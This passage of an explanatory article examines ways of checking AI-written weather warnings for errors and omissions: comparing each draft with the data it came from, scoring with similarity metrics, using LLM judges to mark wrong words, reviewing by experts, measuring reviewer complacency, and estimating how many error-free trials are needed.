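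An LLM can now do the same comparison, but the design is still useful because testing each fact separately shows which one is missing. The test for additions gives only a single verdict on the whole draft.

Dušek and Kasner note that the two-way check doesn't suit texts meant to include only some of the data, unless the selection is explicit. A weather office could make it explicit by listing beforehand which facts a warning must contain. Forecasters, rather than the writing model or the checker, would then decide whether a 30% chance of more than 80 mm is essential.

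### Why resemblance to a forecaster's text is a poor test

Many developers score a generated text by how closely it resembles one a person wrote from the same data. Reiter and Belz, in *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, tested whether such scores track accuracy. In the second experiment with Belz's generators, the 14 readers had the wind data on screen and rated accuracy separately from clarity. The researchers also scored the texts for similarity to forecasts three meteorologists had written from the same data.

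| Text | Accuracy rating (seven-point scale) | Accuracy rank | Similarity rank (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumTime | 5.07 | 1 | 5 |
| Simple template | 4.46 | 2 | 7 |
| Belz's best generator | 4.32 | 3 | 2 |
| Forecasters' texts | 4.11 | 4 | 3 |
| SumTime, hybrid mode | 3.96 | 5 | 1 |
| Belz's weighted-random generator | 3.89 | 6 | 4 |
| Belz's fully random generator | 3.79 | 7 | 6 |

The simple template ranked last on all five similarity scores but second for accuracy. The correlations between similarity and accuracy ranged from −0.12 to −0.38. With only seven kinds of text, these are too weak to show that texts with higher similarity scores are less accurate, but they don't support using similarity to check accuracy. The accuracy ratings also correlated with the clarity ratings (0.58), so some readers may not have judged the two separately.

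One reason for the mismatch is that forecasters describe the same data differently. For 6 October 2000, one meteorologist forecast that the wind would drop to 10 knots or less by late afternoon, and another forecast 5 to 8 knots by evening. A draft faithful to the data could resemble either forecast or neither.

A more recent comparison had a similar result. In *WeatherQA*, Ma, Hua and colleagues (2024) had four US forecasters grade two models' short discussions of storm threats from 0 to 9. A small model trained on forecasters' texts beat GPT-4o on all four similarity scores, for example by 0.27 to 0.14 on BLEU. But the forecasters gave the two models average grades of 2.2 and 2.3, both of which counted as poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that the trained model had mainly learned the format.

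Within each model's output, texts with higher similarity tended to get somewhat better grades (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.40), but these correlations are too weak to justify approving an individual warning by its similarity score. The grades also reflect forecasting skill, since the models had to predict the storms from weather maps.

### LLM judges and marked words

An LLM judge can mark the exact words that are wrong and name the type of error, which is called span annotation. A reviewer can check a marked phrase much faster than a score for the whole text. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares six LLMs with 45 screened online workers on 1,200 texts about weather, phones and football, but gives no separate results for weather.

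The researchers measured agreement by how much the marks overlap. If a judge marks "easing by midnight" (18 characters) and a person marks only "by midnight" (11), the overlap covers 61% of the judge's mark and all of the person's. The F1 score, which combines these two shares, is 0.76. When the error types also had to match, the best model, o3-mini, scored 0.33 against the workers and the worst, Llama 3.3, scored 0.18. When the type didn't matter, o3-mini scored 0.46. The researchers' own marks didn't agree closely either, averaging 0.44 on 12 texts when the types had to match.

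Low agreement doesn't show who is right, so the researchers reviewed 108 marks by the models and 108 by the workers. They judged 48% of the models' marks fully correct and 24% plainly incorrect, compared with 45% and 29% of the workers' marks. The rest were partly right, labelled with the wrong error type, or impossible to judge. These are not typical error rates, because the models' sample contained equal numbers of each error type, regardless of how common each type was. They do suggest that an online worker is no better than an LLM at checking for errors.

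Some models often raised false alarms. GPT-4o marked at least one error in 95% of the texts, compared with 71% for the workers, and a model that flags nearly every draft doesn't help an office decide which ones to stop.

The instructions also affected how the judges marked errors. Removing the detailed guidelines cut Llama's agreement with the researchers from 0.20 to 0.11. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its marks from 2.4 to 0.8 per text, because it tended to drop an error if it could find any argument against marking it. The standard prompt also told every judge to mark only what it was sure about. For a warning, an office would probably want doubtful phrases marked too, and accept more false alarms.

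A judge also can't mark information that the draft leaves out, and Kasner and colleagues recommend other methods for omissions. To catch them, the judge needs a second task, such as checking each item in the record and reporting whether the draft conveys it.

All six models date from early 2025 or earlier. Song and colleagues' 2026 study used two newer judges, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they still classified errors in the same weather texts very differently. The strongest models of late 2026 are probably better at reading a forecast table, but it is unclear how many errors in warnings they would miss.

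### Drafts that cite their evidence

A developer can also have the writing model give its evidence, to make the draft easier to check. *Hierarchical AI-Meteorologist* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. A program condenses hourly forecasts into six-hour and daily values. An LLM then writes a summary, three to five keywords, a "proof" that lists the patterns in the forecast tables that support each keyword, and a hazard warning if one seems necessary. A second LLM adapts the style.

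The researchers tried it on forecasts for four cities in October 2025 and published no error rate. For Da Nang, Vietnam, the proof supported a flood warning by citing 130.8 mm of rain on 23 October, which a reader can look up. For Manila, the text described temperatures "slightly below the climatological mean maximum" as a "mild warm anomaly", and the system also chose "warm_anomaly" as a keyword. Sukhorukov and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity about thresholds, but below-normal temperatures are not a warm anomaly by any threshold. Another Manila keyword was "clear_sky", but all nine hourly rows the paper prints for the city have clouds or rain.

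The same model writes the claim and the evidence for it, and no program checks either against the tables, so the evidence can be as wrong as the claim. The evidence still has some value because it can make an error easier to spot, as with the first Manila error, where the evidence and the conclusion are in the same sentence.

A stricter version would link each phrase to a field in the record and have a program display that field's value beside it. The program should also list the fields that no phrase uses. Otherwise the reviewer would see evidence for everything in the draft but no sign that the 30% chance was missing.

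### Expert review against the data

The most thorough check is for people to compare each claim in a text with the data. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) sets out a protocol for this, which also supplied the list of errors for the later contest. Three annotators mark each error and classify it as a wrong number, a wrong name, a wrong word, misleading context, something they can't check, or other. The final list records the majority view.

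Good annotators were hard to find. Candidates had to catch 70% of the known errors in a practice text. Of the 18 who took this test, ten made no effort, four failed, and three went on to do the work. Those three found 418 errors in 21 basketball reports.

Even these three annotators missed errors. At least two of them agreed on the type of 397 errors, and in 103 of those cases (26%) the third marked nothing. Most of these cases seem to have been oversights. On average, each annotator missed about 12% of the errors on which the other two agreed. The real miss rate must be higher, because an error that only one annotator noticed was left off the list. One annotator missed 20% of the wrong names, 34% of the wrong words and 9 of the 19 cases of misleading context.

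A weather office would have to change the protocol in two ways. First, the protocol asks annotators to mark statements that are untrue in the real world, but the reviewer of a warning has to compare the draft with the source forecast and mark any unsupported statement as an error, even if it might come true. Second, the reviewer has to look for omissions, which the protocol has no category for. A reviewer who starts from the draft could approve every phrase without noticing that the 30% chance is missing, so it is safer to start from the source forecast and check that each item appears in the draft.

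### The rainfall warning under each check

The table shows what each check should do, if it works as designed, when applied to this invented warning: "Up to 60 mm of rain is likely across the region this evening, easing by midnight. Residents should stay alert." The record-to-draft column covers both a field comparison and an entailment test of each fact.

| Error | Do locked fields prevent it? | Does a draft-to-record comparison find it? | Does a record-to-draft comparison find it? | Can a judge mark it? |
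|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to 60 mm" for 40 to 60 mm | Yes | No, because 60 mm is in the record | Yes, because 40 mm is missing | Yes |
| "likely" | No, if the model writes the linking words | Only with a list of probability words | No | Yes |
| No mention of the 30% chance of more than 80 mm | Yes | No | Yes | No, because there are no words to mark |
| "across the region" for the eastern valleys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
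| "this evening" for 18:00 to 03:00 | Yes | Not if the program accepts 18:00 as evening | Yes, because 03:00 is missing | Yes, as misleading |
| "easing by midnight" | No, if the model writes the linking words | Yes | Only indirectly, because 03:00 is missing | Yes |
| "stay alert" for "leave low ground" | Yes | Yes, if it checks instructions | Yes | Yes, unless it accepts the advice as sensible |

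Each of the seven errors has at least one check that should find it, but no single check covers them all. Comparing the draft with the record finds the most dangerous errors, including the missing 30% chance, and is probably the first check to build. An editor that is given only the message, like the one in *CrisiText*, could not restore the 30%.

The softened instruction shows why an office might want to compare the draft with the record in both ways. Suppose the model had written "There is no need to leave low ground yet". A program that searches for "leave low ground" would find the phrase and pass the draft, but an entailment test should fail it because the instruction to leave doesn't follow from that sentence.

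### Software followed by a reviewer

Offices will usually combine checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of drafts contain an error, software catches 80% of the faulty drafts, and a reviewer catches half of the rest. The share of warnings that go out wrong is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005

or 0.5%. If the reviewer trusts the software's approval and catches only a tenth of the remaining faulty drafts, the result is

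0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.009

or 0.9%, nearly twice as many. That is still better than the 2.5% that would get past the careful reviewer working alone. But it depends on good software. If the software caught fewer than about 44% of faulty drafts and its approval made the reviewer this careless, the office would do better with the careful reviewer and no software.

False alarms can also make reviewers careless. In the same example, if the software also flags 10% of the good drafts, 1,000 drafts will produce 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A reviewer who finds that most alarms are wrong may start to dismiss them.

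The closest real evidence comes from the basketball contest, where software alone found 50% of the errors and the same software with one person found 84%. If the person accepted all the software's correct marks, they also found about two thirds of the errors it had missed, including most of the misleading context. The person clearly still looked beyond what the software had marked. But the software had found half of the statements that were impossible to check, and the final result included only 24% of such statements, so the person must have rejected or reclassified some correct marks.

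A forecaster might do worse than that annotator, who knew there was plenty to find because the basketball reports averaged about 20 errors each. A forecaster who has approved many good drafts in a row has less reason to check the next one closely. The errors that get past software may also be harder for people to catch, since the annotators in the 2020 study overlooked wrong words and misleading context more often than wrong names.

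There seems to be no direct study of how much people who review AI-written warnings rely on the draft. An office could measure this by planting errors in practice drafts, perhaps 20 in total, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Reviewers could also write down the place, times and instruction from the record before they see the draft, so that the draft's wording can't influence what they expect to find.

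### How many clean trials are enough

An office that tests its whole process on 300 warnings and finds no errors might conclude that errors are practically impossible. But if the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would still be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so at 95% confidence, the test rules out only rates above about 1%. The shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials. By the exact calculation, the production assistant in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, which gave no false reassurance in 66 responses, could have a true rate of up to 4.4%.

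Thomson and Reiter suggest that computer-written medical reports would need fewer than one error per 1,000 reports to support doctors' decisions. If a weather office adopted a similar standard, it would need about 3,000 trials without an error to show that its warnings met it.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the warnings the office will send. Three hundred drafts about the same storm are not 300 independent trials, and 300 routine rain forecasts reveal little about errors in hurricane warnings. An office should therefore test severe cases separately, using archived or invented records if it has too few real ones.

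### Time, and when to use a fixed template

A program can compare the values in a warning with those in its record almost instantly. In Kasner and colleagues' study, o3-mini took about 22 seconds per text and cost $3.60 per thousand texts, while the online workers took just over two minutes and cost about $500 per thousand. Careful marking is slower. Thomson and Reiter's basketball reports averaged 289 words and took 20 to 30 minutes each to mark. At that pace, a 60-word warning would take about five minutes, though one with few errors should take less time.

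A five-minute wait is acceptable for a flood expected tomorrow, but not for a tornado already on the ground. For urgent hazards, an office could run the software checks and, if the draft fails, send a fixed template filled in from the record instead of generating another draft. The template also makes sense if the checking software is down or no reviewer is free before the deadline.

The drawback of templates would mostly be their style. The simple template in Reiter and Belz's experiment ranked second of seven for accuracy but sixth for clarity. One of its forecasts describes the wind as "becoming 08-13 in the mid-afternoon backing WSW in the early evening" and continues this way until midnight. Forecasters who write a template before the season starts have time to make it clearer than that and test it on readers.

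A template cannot correct an incomplete record. If the end time is missing, the program should stop and prompt the forecaster for it, because a template that skips the empty field would produce a warning with no end time without anyone noticing. A person should also write or closely check the warning for any event that no template fits, such as a dam failure during a snowstorm, even if that takes a few minutes longer.
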